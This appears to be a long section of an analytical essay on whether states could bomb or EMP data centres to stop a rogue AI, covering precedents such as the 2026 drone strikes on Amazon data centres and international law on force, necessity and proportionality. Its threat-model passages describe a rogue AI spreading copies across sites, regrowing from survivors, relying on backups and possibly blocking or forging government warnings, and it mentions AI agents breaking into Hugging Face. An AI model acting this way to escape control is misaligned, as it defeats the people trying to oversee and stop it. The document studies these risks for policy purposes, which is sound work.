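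Supporters of strikes often answer the objection about retaliation by citing past attacks. Readers of the TIME article noted that Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack led to war. But Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a data centre in China were bombed. The 1981 strike may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. A government that lost a data centre might likewise build its next one underground.

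Scher and colleagues also cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That precedent is not very reassuring either, because the United States was at war with Iran within nine months.

### Why copies matter

Destroying a known training site is a fairly well-defined task. The processors have to work together for weeks or months, and bombing them ends the training run. The developer may have saved a partly trained model elsewhere, but can't finish it without another cluster. The strike therefore delays the developer by roughly the time it takes to find or build one.

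After training, people or an AI agent can copy a model's weights and run them on much less hardware than training required, so copies may be working in many places. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them. Vermeer left conventional strikes out of RAND's comparison of worldwide responses to a rogue AI because they seemed too hard to carry out on that scale.

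Suppose a rogue AI is running at n sites and an attack disables each one with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site survives is

1 − sⁿ

If an AI is running at 20 sites and each strike independently has a 95% chance of disabling its site, the chance that at least one site survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attack would therefore probably fail to eradicate the AI.

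| Number of sites | Chance that at least one survives, if each strike is 95% reliable | The same, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attackers would need each strike to be about 99.7% reliable to have a 95% chance of disabling all 20 sites, assuming they know where every site is. If there is only a 50% chance that their list of sites is complete, the chance that a copy survives an attack with 95% reliable strikes rises from 64% to 82%.

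The strikes might not be independent. If they all relied on the same intelligence, they would tend to succeed or fail together. That would make it more likely that every strike succeeded, but if the intelligence was wrong, most of the sites could keep running.

The AI could also spread again from any sites that survive. On average, one of the 20 sites would survive the attack, and growing from one site back to 20 takes about 4.3 doublings. That would take 26 hours if the number of sites doubled every six hours, or 13 days if it doubled every three days.

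A second wave of strikes would help if it came quickly. It would reduce the chance of a surviving copy from 64% to about 5% if launched before any regrowth. If the survivors had already doubled once, the chance would be 9%, and after four doublings it would be 43%. With a doubling time of six hours, four doublings take one day. These figures are optimistic because they assume the attackers find every new site as reliably as they found the first 20.

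An attack that leaves one site running can still be useful if it gives defenders time to patch the machines the AI would otherwise enter next. But twenty strikes on shared data centres could destroy the equipment of thousands of customers, kill staff and people living nearby, and still be more likely than not to leave a copy running.

### What attacks have done in practice

Israel carried out what may have been the first airstrike in direct response to a cyberattack. On 5 May 2019, during two days of heavy fighting with militants in Gaza, its military announced that it had stopped an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building where it said the hackers worked. Israel gave few details of the attempted cyberattack and did not publish evidence about who was in the building.

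By Israel's account, its cyber defences had already stopped Hamas's attack, so bombing the hackers could only have prevented later ones. The bombing may have set Hamas back, but it did not end the group's hacking. In February 2020 the Israeli military said Hamas had tried to get into soldiers' phones by posing as young women online. Bombing a group of hackers can stop work that needs those particular people, but a worm or an uncontrolled agent would keep running without them.

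The bombing of Iraq's electricity system in 1991 did far more harm to civilians. A US-led coalition attacked most of the country's power plants during the Gulf War. A Harvard University team that visited that spring reported that generation had fallen to about 4% of its pre-war level by the war's end. Water pumps and sewage treatment plants stopped working, and diseases such as cholera and typhoid spread.

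Planners had wanted crews to spare the equipment that would take longest to replace, but the crews often hit it. Iraq's leaders also kept more of their communications than the planners had expected, partly because the networks had alternative routes. An attack on a rogue AI's power supply could likewise leave the AI running while civilians lose power and water, since data centres have backup generators and most homes and water systems have much less protection.

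Nobody knows exactly how many people died from the power losses. A survey by Ascherio and colleagues, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1992, estimated that about 47,000 more young children than normal died in the first eight months of 1991. That figure combines the effects of the war, the uprisings that followed and trade sanctions. Surveys after 2003 found no large, lasting rise in child mortality, which casts some doubt on the earlier estimates. Even if the true number was much lower, the harm reached people far from any military target and continued after the bombing stopped.

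The closest precedent for bombing an AI data centre was on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a nearby drone strike, according to Amazon, or by debris from a downed drone, according to Clancy and Naugle (2026) in *AI Sovereignty*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers these strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

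According to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026), the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some places water used to put out fires did further damage. Customers lost computing, storage and database services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software among the services disrupted.

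Many customers had prepared for the loss of one data centre but not two. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard disaster recovery plans. On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. Engineers first had to repair the buildings and their power supply, which would not have been necessary after a network disconnection.

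Iran's military gain is much less clear. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Any customer with up-to-date copies in another region could have moved its work there. A rogue AI with copies elsewhere could do the same, while a local business that had relied on the standard backup plan would be offline.

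The attack also showed that fairly cheap drones can disable very expensive computing facilities. This supports one assumption behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that even a much weaker state can sabotage a large AI project. But Iran was already at war, so the attack does not show how a country at peace would respond to losing a data centre. About a month later, Iran threatened American technology companies in the Gulf and the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE. It had not carried out those threats when Clancy and Naugle wrote in June.

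### Nuclear electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. Vermeer considers whether the United States could use such pulses as a last resort against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. In principle, the United States would not need to know which buildings the AI was in. Vermeer concludes that the option would make sense only in the most extreme circumstances, and only if several doubtful assumptions held.

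The electromagnetic pulses would first have to destroy enough of the computers the AI was using. The fastest part of a pulse damages electronics by creating sudden high voltages in wires, and long cables pick up more of it than short ones. But buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows can reduce its strength about tenfold, and many large data centres are built in a similar way. Modern electronics also often have some protection against static electricity, which helps them withstand the pulse. Vermeer thinks the real effect is probably unknowable without setting off a pulse.

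Nuclear tests provide a little evidence. In July 1962 the United States detonated a weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and some street lights failed in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. The test also damaged several satellites. Those results are weak evidence of how a modern server in a metal-clad building would fare.

The attack would also need many weapons. The pulse from one detonation can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attackers would have to wait between detonations for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long. Targeting only known data centres would take fewer weapons, but the attackers would again have to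 know where the AI was.

Even a technically successful attack could harm people more than the AI. A slower part of the pulse can badly damage power lines and transformers, so a shielded data centre might keep running on its generators while nearby homes and hospitals lost electricity for months. People would also lose systems they needed to find surviving copies of the AI, as they would in an internet shutdown. Vermeer warns that such an attack would be extremely counterproductive if the AI could recover from backups or had shielded robots.

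Russia or China might also respond to the pulses with their own nuclear weapons, because American warheads exploding overhead and disabling their infrastructure would look exactly like a first strike. Yudkowsky is willing to risk a nuclear response to a conventional airstrike, but he opposes using nuclear weapons against data centres. He considers the taboo on using them first one of the great achievements since 1945, and says a conventional missile would be enough.

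The United States could reduce the danger by warning other nuclear powers and explaining its purpose. But they would have to believe the warning within hours, while some of their own systems were failing. A rogue AI that had entered government networks might also block the message or send a false one.

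## International law on using force against civilian infrastructure

Two bodies of law apply when one state bombs a data centre in another. The UN Charter governs whether the state may use force there at all. The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, governs what its forces may attack and how much harm they may do to civilians. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the strikes of March 2026, stresses that the law of war binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A state acting in lawful self-defence can therefore still commit a war crime by attacking a building that isn't a lawful target. Nor does attacking only lawful targets make a state's use of force legal under the Charter.

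Lawyers developed both sets of rules for violence that people direct. A worm or a rogue AI may have nobody directing it, and the rules then give some odd results.

### Self-defence and the ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against other states. A state may still use force on another's territory if the other state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence.

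Consent is the simplest of these. In the PlugX clean-up, each country chose which of its own networks to clean, so nobody had to argue about sovereignty. The Security Council can act against any threat to international peace, whether or not anyone is directing it. In September 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, and it could presumably do the same for a rogue AI. But any of the five permanent members can veto action, and a member that hosted the data centre or the AI's developer would have an obvious reason to do so.

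Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. The Tallinn Manual, whose second edition was published in 2017, applies the same test to cyber operations. An international group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual isn't binding, but debate usually starts from it. The experts agreed that a cyber operation that kills people or causes serious physical damage can be an armed attack, and that theft and spying are not. They disagreed about purely economic disasters, such as a stock market crash.

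The agent that Colgan and colleagues imagined in a shared data centre would probably not meet this test, because it steals money and enters hospital systems without directly killing anyone. It might meet the test if it shut down a water plant and people died as a result.

Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001, the Security Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence, and many states now accept that it covers attacks by armed groups. *Self-defence and non-state actors* argues that a state may lawfully use force against such a group on another state's territory. The ICJ has been more cautious, and in 2004 it described self-defence as a response to an attack by a state. Even the wider view assumes that people decided to attack. Governments have said very little about whether they would extend it to software that nobody directs.

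Most of the Tallinn experts thought an accident could be an armed attack. Their example was a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks another country's infrastructure, which they judged only by its scale and effects. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) supports this approach on the practical ground that there may be no human intention to find when AI makes the decisions. But in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, between Iran and the United States, the ICJ gave weight to the lack of evidence that a missile and a mine had been aimed specifically at the United States. If aim matters, a runaway agent's actions are not an armed attack, even if they kill many people.

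The experts' view seems better for the victims, but it could let a state bomb another over an accident. The requirement that self-defence be necessary limits this risk. If the government that launched the agent is already trying to stop it, bombing that government's territory is hard to justify.

A private company's accident usually does not count as an act of its government. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* gives two common grounds for holding a state responsible for an operation: one of its own bodies, such as the army or an intelligence agency, carried it out, or someone else did so on its instructions or under its direction or control. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face probably meets neither condition, so a foreign victim of a similar break-in could not have treated it as an attack by the United States.

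Self-defence gives even less support to bombing a data centre where a company or government is only training a dangerous system. Some states reject any use of force before an attack has begun. States that accept it usually cite the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed a rebel supply ship on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in six months does not meet that standard. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981.

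MIRI's draft treaty would let its members strike banned projects. Members could perhaps consent to such strikes in advance, but a treaty can't remove the rights of a country that never joined it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives the Charter priority over other treaties. Strikes on non-members would therefore be illegal under present law unless they qualified as self-defence or the Security Council approved them.

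### When the host government cannot or will not act

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state attacked by an armed group may use force in the group's host country if the host government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States, Turkey, Canada and Australia used this argument in 2014 and 2015 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, argue that the UN Charter contains no such exception and that powerful states will decide for themselves which governments are "unable". Most of the Tallinn experts accepted the doctrine, but a minority thought force required the host state's consent or the Security Council's approval.

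The "unwilling or unable" doctrine appears to suit a rogue AI, since a host government might want to help but lack the engineers to find the server rack the AI is running on. But the doctrine only expands where a state may defend itself, and there must still be an armed attack. Supporters also generally expect the victim state to ask the host to act first and to allow it reasonable time, during which a fast-spreading agent could reach many more places.

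"Unable" could also cover more countries than the doctrine's supporters intend. If an agent in Virginia were killing people in Mexico, the Mexican government could argue that the United States was unable to act, citing Colgan and colleagues on the gaps in US electricity law. The US government would surely reject the argument, but it would struggle to explain why the doctrine applies to Syria and not to the United States.

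### Countermeasures and necessity

Two other legal grounds can excuse milder measures, such as remotely disabling a foreign server. Both appear in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

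A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. It must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible as far as possible. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the other state stop, although it may skip some of the formalities in an emergency.

A state may take countermeasures only against another state that has broken international law, so it cannot take them against an agent itself. It may be able to take them against the country that hosts the agent. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations as well. France, Germany and Japan broadly agree, while the United Kingdom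 and Israel doubt that it is binding there. Even if it is, the host breaches it only if it knows about the agent and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it. A government that takes those steps without success has not breached the duty, so other states may not take countermeasures against it.

Necessity fits a threat that spreads without anyone directing it, such as a computer worm or an oil slick, much better because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity.

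Under Article 25, a state can rely on necessity only if the measure is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously harm an essential interest of another affected state or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation, which could exclude a government whose own military had released the agent.

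The first condition would rule out many operations. If the hosting company would suspend the agent's account when asked, disabling the server is not the only way to stop the agent. In a 1997 ruling on a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers it feared. The condition about other states' interests protects bystanders. Disabling one rented server would probably satisfy it, but disabling a building that holds a regional hospital's records might not.

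The Tallinn Manual experts were divided on whether necessity can ever excuse the use of force. The articles on state responsibility do not let a state use it to excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression. The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* does not settle the question because the wreck was not on another country's territory. A state that bombed a foreign data centre and pleaded necessity would be making a claim that no court has accepted.

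Germany and the Netherlands have said that necessity can justify some cyber operations, and Japanese officials have cited it as a possible basis for disabling servers abroad under Japan's new law. The United Kingdom may not need this justification for minor operations, because its government argues that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, deleting malware from a foreign computer does not necessarily break international law if it does little harm. France argues that there is such a rule and that cyber operations can violate it.

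An automated response could break these rules by accident. Haataja warns in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that AI makes unpredictable and unintended effects more likely. The army's summary, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, concludes that states can lawfully use autonomous cyber tools if the effects stay within their own territory. If the effects reach other countries, they may violate those countries' sovereignty or even the ban on force, and the threshold for either is uncertain. The self-spreading "digital vermin" in Vermeer's paper would cross many borders in the first hour.

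### Does the law of war apply to software?

The law of war applies only during an armed conflict. An international conflict begins when states use armed force against each other. A non-international conflict requires prolonged fighting in which at least one side is an organised armed group, according to a test the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set out in 1995. Courts look for signs of organisation, such as a chain of command, the ability to plan operations and enough discipline to enforce the rules.

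Fighting a rogue AI is arguably not an armed conflict, any more than fighting a fire at an oil refinery would be. A rogue AI is not a state and has no human members. It also has no person or institution that could perform the duties of a party to a conflict, such as caring for wounded enemies and punishing its own war criminals. If so, human rights law and the rules on policing would apply instead, including the strict test for lethal force from the Moscow theatre case. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, identifies autonomy as the feature of AI that causes the most serious legal difficulties.

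One reply is that some AI agents are better organised than many militias. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged messages and divided up the work. An armed group also remains a party to a conflict even if it ignores the rules. But the group could obey them if its leaders chose to, and the other side can negotiate with those leaders or put them on trial. Nobody has shown that this is possible with a population of software agents, and until somebody does, calling them a party to a conflict would achieve little.

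Applying the law of war to a fight with no human enemy would reduce the protection of people near a targeted data centre and give them nothing in return. A practical argument for applying it is that commanders need rules, and the law of war has detailed ones for choosing targets. But those rules are more permissive than human rights law. They allow an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Soldiers accept this because the enemy's soldiers are trying to kill them too, which does not apply here.

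The reply most likely to succeed in court is that bombing another country starts an armed conflict with it, whatever the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, holds that any force a state uses on another's territory without consent starts such a conflict. Some governments and scholars disagree when the attack is aimed only at an armed group. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment undeniably started a conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, even though some of its targets there were American bases. If a court accepted this reply, the law of war would protect civilians from the strike without anyone having to decide what the AI is.

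Human rights law may not protect people abroad from an airstrike. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims had not been within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view, saying that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its actions affect them directly and foreseeably. The Committee was interpreting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States does not accept as applying outside its territory. If neither human rights law nor the law of war applied to a strike on a rogue AI, a technician killed in it would have less legal protection than one killed in a war.

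A civilian who launches an agent during a war is also hard to classify legally. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, an act counts as taking a direct part only if it causes harm in a single causal step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) apply this test to three volunteer hackers. The first has a language model draft an attack program and then runs it. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both take a direct part. The third gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves them to choose how to attack. Under the guidance, this hacker probably does not take a direct part and would be treated like a scientist who designs weapons.

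That result seems wrong, since someone who lays a landmine and walks away does take a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues reply that the person who lays a mine has already made the important decisions, whereas the agents make them after the hacker has left. They suggest asking how much the hacker had decided when launching the agents, but find that current tools for overseeing AI do not record this.

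### Which data centres are military objectives

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on targets. The United States, Iran and Israel have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who directed the Tallinn Manual project, emphasises in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026) that both parts are necessary.

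A data centre can meet the test because of its current use or a firm plan for its future use. Just Security gives the example of a centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for military operations. A centre that stores only the personnel files of park rangers does not qualify, even if the army employs them. A cloud company's contract with an army is not enough either, because the army must be using that particular building.

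Attackers must establish beforehand that a building is a military objective, and the prevailing view is that they must treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies. Taken literally, this is an admission that Iran attacked the centres without knowing their role.

Lawyers still disagree about whether Iran's drone strikes on the data centres were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centres that support military AI can qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. Just Security declines to reach a verdict because nobody has published evidence of how any army was using the buildings, and it doubts that the United States kept its most sensitive work there.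 Withholding judgment is the most defensible position on the published facts, although a prosecutor would want to know what evidence Iran had when it launched the drones. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. That would be a new rule, and it would give armies that depend on cloud computing an incentive to place military systems in civilian data centres for protection.

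Data centres usually have backups elsewhere, which makes it harder to judge the military advantage of attacking one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that attackers must assess this advantage without regard to backups. Just Security agrees that a backup does not stop a data centre from being a military objective, but considers the backup later, when weighing the advantage against the harm to civilians. Just Security's approach is more sensible. If an army can switch to another site within minutes, destroying the first one gains the attacker very little, so even slight harm to civilians would be excessive.

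Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres on a large scale in October 2026. Russia said it had struck four in Ukraine to disrupt communications, military logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). In about a week, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six large data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, and a facility used by the bank Sberbank. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, and that Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the two countries' legal justifications.

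Russia's stated reason at least matches the legal test, though Russia would still need evidence for each building. Retaliation does not meet the test, because Article 52 of Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects and both countries are parties to the protocol. Ukraine would therefore have to show that the Yandex buildings were being used to support the Russian military.

The same test makes it hard to justify bombing a data centre to stop a rogue AI. If no party to a conflict is using the AI, the data centre does not contribute to anyone's military action. Stopping the AI might save thousands of lives, but saving lives in general is not a military advantage. The law of war therefore gives more protection to a data centre that hosts an uncontrolled agent than to one that hosts an army's agent, even if the uncontrolled agent is more dangerous.

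### Shared buildings and indirect harm

A data centre that serves both an army and civilians is a dual-use object. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, according to most lawyers, an army's use of one part can turn the whole building into a military objective. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, recommends more care. It separately assesses the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications.

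The proportionality rule in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that if a building is a military objective and an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest, harm to its civilian parts does not count under this rule. The ICRC holds that it does. Suppose an army rents 5 of the 1,000 server racks in a data center. On the American view, an attacker who destroys the building can ignore the other 995 racks, while on the ICRC's view the attacker must count every rack that it can identify as civilian.

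The ICRC's view is more convincing for data centres. The American approach makes some sense for a bridge, where military and civilian traffic use the same roadway, but two neighbouring server racks may share only a roof and a power supply. Defenders of the American approach can reply that an attacker rarely knows what is in each rack, and that an army could protect its servers by surrounding them with civilian ones. Both points are true, but under the ICRC's rule attackers have to count only the civilian harm they can foresee, and they may still strike if the military advantage is large enough.

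Foreseeable death, injury or physical damage outside the building counts on both views. If a hospital loses its records and patients die as a result, the attacker should have counted those deaths. Just Security reports a consensus that inconvenience does not count. If people in Dubai could not check their bank balances, that would count only if, for example, they went hungry as a result. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service counts when it causes no physical harm.

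This leaves a large gap, because most of what a data centre's customers lose is neither a life nor a physical object. If a small business closes for good because its only data was in the building, that loss may not count at all. The gap is wider still because attackers only have to weigh harm they can foresee, and they can foresee less when they know less about the tenants. Cloud companies keep the location of their customers' data secret for good security reasons. A court should at least ask whether the attacker tried to find out whose data was there.

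### Whether disabling a system is an attack

The rules on proportionality, and most of those on precautions, apply only to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence. Dropping a bomb qualifies, but governments disagree about an operation that makes a computer stop working without damaging it. Israel requires physical damage. France counts any operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily. The ICRC also takes a broad view. Most of the Tallinn experts took a middle position, counting a loss of function if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. Some of them would also count it if the operating system has to be reinstalled. Biggio and Kastelic (2026) examine such differences between states in a study for UNIDIR.

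The narrow view is hard to accept because it would let a state at war remotely disable every computer in a hospital without asking whether the harm was excessive, provided that the machines worked again after a restart and nobody was expected to die. The broad view could remove commanders' incentive to choose milder methods, because if cutting a network link for an hour is an attack, lawyers must review it much as they would review a bombing. The duty to choose less harmful means reduces that risk, since a temporary disconnection will nearly always do less harm than a bomb.

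It is also disputed whether the ban on attacking civilian objects covers data. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it does not, because data cannot be seen or touched and so is not an "object". CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, from an online guide by the centre that commissioned the manual, treats this as an open question. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not define "object". It also notes that Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of malware designed to destroy data and systems in Ukraine. If data is not an object, erasing a hospital's records from a server may not be a war crime, even though burning the same records on paper is.

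### Precautions and specially protected sites

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would give a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If the target is a data centre, Just Security suggests a cyber operation that disables particular servers, or a strike on only the part of the building that holds them. An attacker might also be able to cut the fibre-optic cables outside. Anyone planning to bomb the building should explain why none of these would work.

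Defenders must also do what is feasible to keep military equipment away from civilians. Armies can build their own data centres, as South Korea has, or use separate portable ones. If they must share data centres with civilians, they can at least avoid buildings that host medical records. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that governments make many of these choices in peacetime, when they decide where to put data centres and how to protect them.

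The protocol gives extra protection to a few kinds of infrastructure. Article 54 bans attacks on things that civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking water installations, when the purpose is to deny them to the population. It exempts supplies that only the armed forces use and installations that directly support military action, but an attacker may not leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to flee. Bombing a power plant to stop an agent would not break this rule merely because water pumps failed, since cutting off water was not the purpose, but the failure would still count as indirect harm.

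Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only if the site gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. It also extends to nearby military objectives if attacking them could cause such a release. This could include data centres built next to nuclear plants for reliable electricity, such as the campus Amazon bought beside the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania in 2024. The United States does not accept Article 56 as customary law, though it would presumably want other states to respect it at Susquehanna.

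### The warrants over Ukraine's power grid

On 5 March 2024 the ICC announced arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash of the long-range air force and Viktor Sokolov of the Black Sea Fleet, over strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between 10 October 2022 and at least 9 March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible for directing attacks against civilian objects, for causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and for the crime against humanity of inhumane acts.

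Khan (2024) explains in *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* that the application argued the expected harm to civilians was "clearly excessive" even where an installation may have been a military objective. The prosecutor therefore did not have to prove that every power plant was civilian. The word "clearly" makes the crime harder to prove than a breach of the protocol, which requires only that the harm be excessive.

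In June 2024 the court issued warrants over the same campaign for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, according to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024). Russia replied that it does not target civilians and that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024).

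The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual supports part of Russia's argument. It says that power stations are generally important enough to a state's military to be lawful targets, as the Center for Civil Liberties, a Ukrainian human rights group, acknowledges. The ICRC presumes the opposite and regards the parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians as "in principle civilian objects", according to Newsday. Even if a power station is a lawful target, attackers must still consider the harm to civilians. Months of strikes that leave millions of people without heating in winter are much harder to defend than one strike on a substation that supplies an air base.

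The judges issued the warrants on "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than the proof needed to convict at trial. The court has kept the warrants secret, so outsiders can't see how the judges assessed individual power plants. A UN commission of inquiry, which cannot convict anyone, concluded in October 2026 that Russian authorities had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity (deHahn, 2026, *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says*). *Russia's Strikes on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure as a Crime Against Humanity* (Schmitt, 2026) examines the same question.

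Enforcement is weak. The ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* page lists the general as at large, and the court can't hold a trial without the defendant. *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash* (Sukhov, 2026) reported that the United States imposed sanctions on the court in October 2026. A commander who orders a strike on a foreign power grid or data centre is therefore unlikely to face trial soon, but may be unable to travel safely to the court's more than 120 member countries.

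### The shared data centre across a border

Suppose the same colocation data centre, whose tenants include a hospital, is in one country and the agent's victims are in another. The agent has disabled a water treatment plant, and people have died. The host government refuses to help.

| Question | The host's intelligence service runs the agent | Nobody directs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the host state responsible? | Yes, because the service is part of the state | Only for failing to stop the agent, if that duty is binding |
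| May the victim disable the agent's servers remotely? | Yes, as a countermeasure | Probably, by pleading necessity |
| May the victim use force in the host country? | Yes, if the deaths are serious enough to make this an armed attack and nothing milder would work | Only if self-defence covers undirected software, which is very doubtful |
| Would the law of war apply to an airstrike? | Yes | Yes, on the ICRC's view |
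| Is the building a military objective? | Probably, if the agent's attacks are part of the host's military action | No |

If the intelligence service were behind the agent, the victim would still have to consider the other tenants. On the American view it could ignore the destruction of their servers, but on any view it would have to consider the possible deaths of staff and neighbours in the blast, and of hospital patients left without their records. It would have to weigh these deaths against the advantage of destroying only one copy of the agent. If the service could restart the agent elsewhere within an hour, the advantage would be an hour's interruption, and almost any deaths would be excessive. If this were the only site with suitable processors, the strike could prevent attacks for weeks, and might be lawful if carried out at night after a warning. The victim would first have to rule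 out disabling the servers remotely or cutting the cables.

If nobody is directing the agent, an airstrike would almost certainly be illegal. The victim state would probably have no right to use force in the host country, and the bombing would start an armed conflict in which the targeted building was a civilian object. The officers who ordered the strike could face charges for deliberately attacking it. They might argue that the agent was killing people, but this would make the strike lawful only if courts interpreted "military action" broadly enough to include harm that no army or armed group is causing.

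A limited remote operation would be easier to justify legally. If the victim disabled only the agent's servers after the host had refused to act, it could argue that this was the only way to prevent more deaths and did no serious harm to the host country. It would need to locate those servers accurately, because the argument would fail if the operation also took the hospital offline. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether the state that acted must compensate those it accidentally harmed. The other tenants could therefore have lawful grounds for complaint and still receive nothing.

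## Emergency shutdown orders and plans made in advance

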